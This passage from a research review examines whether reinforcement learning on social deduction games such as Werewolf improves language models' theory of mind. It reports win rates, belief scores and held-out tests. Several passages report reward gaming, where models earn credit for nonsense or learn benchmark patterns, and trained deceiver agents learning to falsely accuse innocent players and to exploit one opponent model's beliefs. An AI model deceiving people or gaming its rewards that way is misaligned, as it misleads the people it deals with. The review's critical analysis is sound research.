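and each turn in a losing game gets about −0.58. If the seer announced what it had found in both wins and stayed silent in the six losses, it will announce its findings more often. A foolish remark in a winning game gets the same credit, so the loop needs many games to separate good habits from luck. The main run used 180 updates of 288 games each, or about 52,000 games.

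### Trained games and new games

He and colleagues then tested the model in the three trained games and three held-out ones (Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon). Copies of Qwen3-4B played on one side and Gemma-3-27B on the other.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Wins in trained games | Wins in held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| With GPT-5's playbook | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
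| Main run, 180 updates | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| Main run, 240 updates | 85.6% | 44.7% |
| Repeat of main run, 180 updates | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Ten smaller runs, average after 240 updates | 75.0% | 45.8% |

The gain in the trained games is large and reliable. The gain in the held-out games, from 39% to 54%, was measured at the point in the main run where the held-out score was highest, and a repeat of the same training ended with no gain. The results of the ten smaller runs were not selected this way, so their gain of about 7 points over the untrained model is probably a better estimate of how much the training helps in held-out games.

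Results from Qwen3 models of different sizes support this reading. After the same training, the versions with 1.7, 4 and 32 billion parameters all won 81% to 82% of the trained games, but they won 37%, 54% and 56% of the held-out games, respectively. Since the smallest model matched one almost 20 times its size in the trained games, winning those games against Gemma evidently doesn't require much general reasoning.

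### What the agents learned to do

The clearest change was in how the majority side coordinated its votes. In Werewolf, seers announced what they had found in 63% of their speeches and villagers voted unanimously in 64% of rounds, both up from the 35% measured after imitation training. In 37 of 60 games, all the villagers voted for the same wolf on the first day, and they won 36 of those games.

The agents often coordinated by copying one another. In one game, the seer said that two players "are pushing for Shirley to be targeted". The other three villagers repeated this word for word, including Shirley, who was talking about herself. The village exiled a wolf and won. Voting together behind a real seer is good strategy, but villagers can do it without considering whether the speaker is honest. Copying could be disastrous against a wolf like Dora, who claims to be the seer.

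Some learned behaviour suggests worse reasoning about others. In Chameleon, every player except one, the Chameleon, knows a secret word, and each player gives a one-word clue to prove they know it. After reinforcement learning, 20% of clues named the secret word itself, up from 5%. A player who considered what the Chameleon would learn from such a clue would avoid giving it.

In speeches labelled by Claude Sonnet 5.5, deceivers accused players they knew to be innocent more often (34% of speeches, up from 22%) but stated known falsehoods less often (8%, down from 13%). An accusation is harder to disprove than a false claim about the game.

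The new methods worked mainly against Gemma, the opponent used in training. The hidden side's win rate against Gemma rose from 52% to 74%, but it stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B, which the hidden side had not played in training. The majority side improved against both models. The deceivers seem to have learned what Gemma in particular tends to believe, rather than how to predict listeners in general.

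### Rewarding beliefs as well as wins

Rewarding a model only for winning does not always work. When Zhang, Zhai and colleagues tried it in Werewolf, the model's average reward peaked at about 0.88, then fell to 0.38. The model in He and colleagues' study was first trained to imitate winning play, which may have made its later training more stable.

*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also started with imitation. The researchers then had one model play every seat in Werewolf and rewarded whichever side won. One side always wins, however badly everyone plays, so the model could earn rewards even for repeating instructions or writing nonsense. To prevent this, they had GPT-5 check each statement and withhold credit from poor ones. The trained model raised the wolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%.

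Zhang, Zhai and colleagues addressed the problem by rewarding beliefs directly. At certain points, an agent lists the players it thinks are wolves, and the program scores the list by

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R),

where P is the share of the named players who are wolves and R is the share of the wolves that the agent named. If there are three wolves and the agent names two players, one of them a wolf, P is 1/2, R is 1/3 and the score is 0.4.

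With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third. The larger gain on the third day suggests the model learned to use the evidence that builds up during a game, instead of just making better first guesses.

The researchers then trained whole village teams, rewarding both correct beliefs and success at moving votes in the intended direction. In nine-player Werewolf, the village's win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95% during training. The village won 72% to 96% of its games against nine models, with belief scores of 0.52 to 0.64. The win rate kept rising after the belief scores had stopped improving steadily, so better beliefs probably explain only part of the gain.

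### Practising on belief questions

Models can also be trained without games, by rewarding correct answers to questions about false-belief stories. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that a model with only 0.5 billion parameters improved from 24% to 86% on fourth-order questions, although its training included questions only up to the third order.

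Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, give reason to doubt that this result shows a general skill. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on first- to third-order questions from the same benchmark, Hi-ToM. It then answered 73% of first-order questions correctly, 78% of second-order, 87% of third-order and 94% of fourth-order. A model that had learned to work through nested beliefs should do best on first-order questions, so this one more likely learned a pattern in how the stories were built.

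The trained models scored between 57% and 62% on OpenToM, a set of stories left out of training, regardless of which stories they were trained on. Without this training, the model scored 59% when it reasoned step by step.

### Telling better theory of mind from better play

Testing agents with new partners, changed incentives, belief scores and held-out games would help to separate improvements in theory of mind from other gains. Held-out games can expose habits that work in only one game. Belief scores are less informative if training rewarded the same score.

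| Study | Held-out games | New partners | Changed incentives | Belief scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and colleagues | Yes, group guessing | No | No | No |
| He and colleagues | Yes, three games | New opponents, but teammates were copies | No | No |
| Zhang, Zhai and colleagues | No | New opponents, but teammates were copies | No | Yes, but training rewarded them |
| Zhang, Xiao and colleagues | No | Yes, mixed teams and people | No | Only for the belief network |
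| Jiang and colleagues, Werewolf | No | No | No | No |

None of the five studies changed the players' incentives. One simple change would be to add a Jester, who wins by being voted out, to a game played by He and colleagues' trained wolves, without training them further. If training taught the wolves to consider what others want, they should stop voting with the majority when the target is probably the Jester. If it taught them only to frame whoever already looks suspicious, they will help the Jester win.
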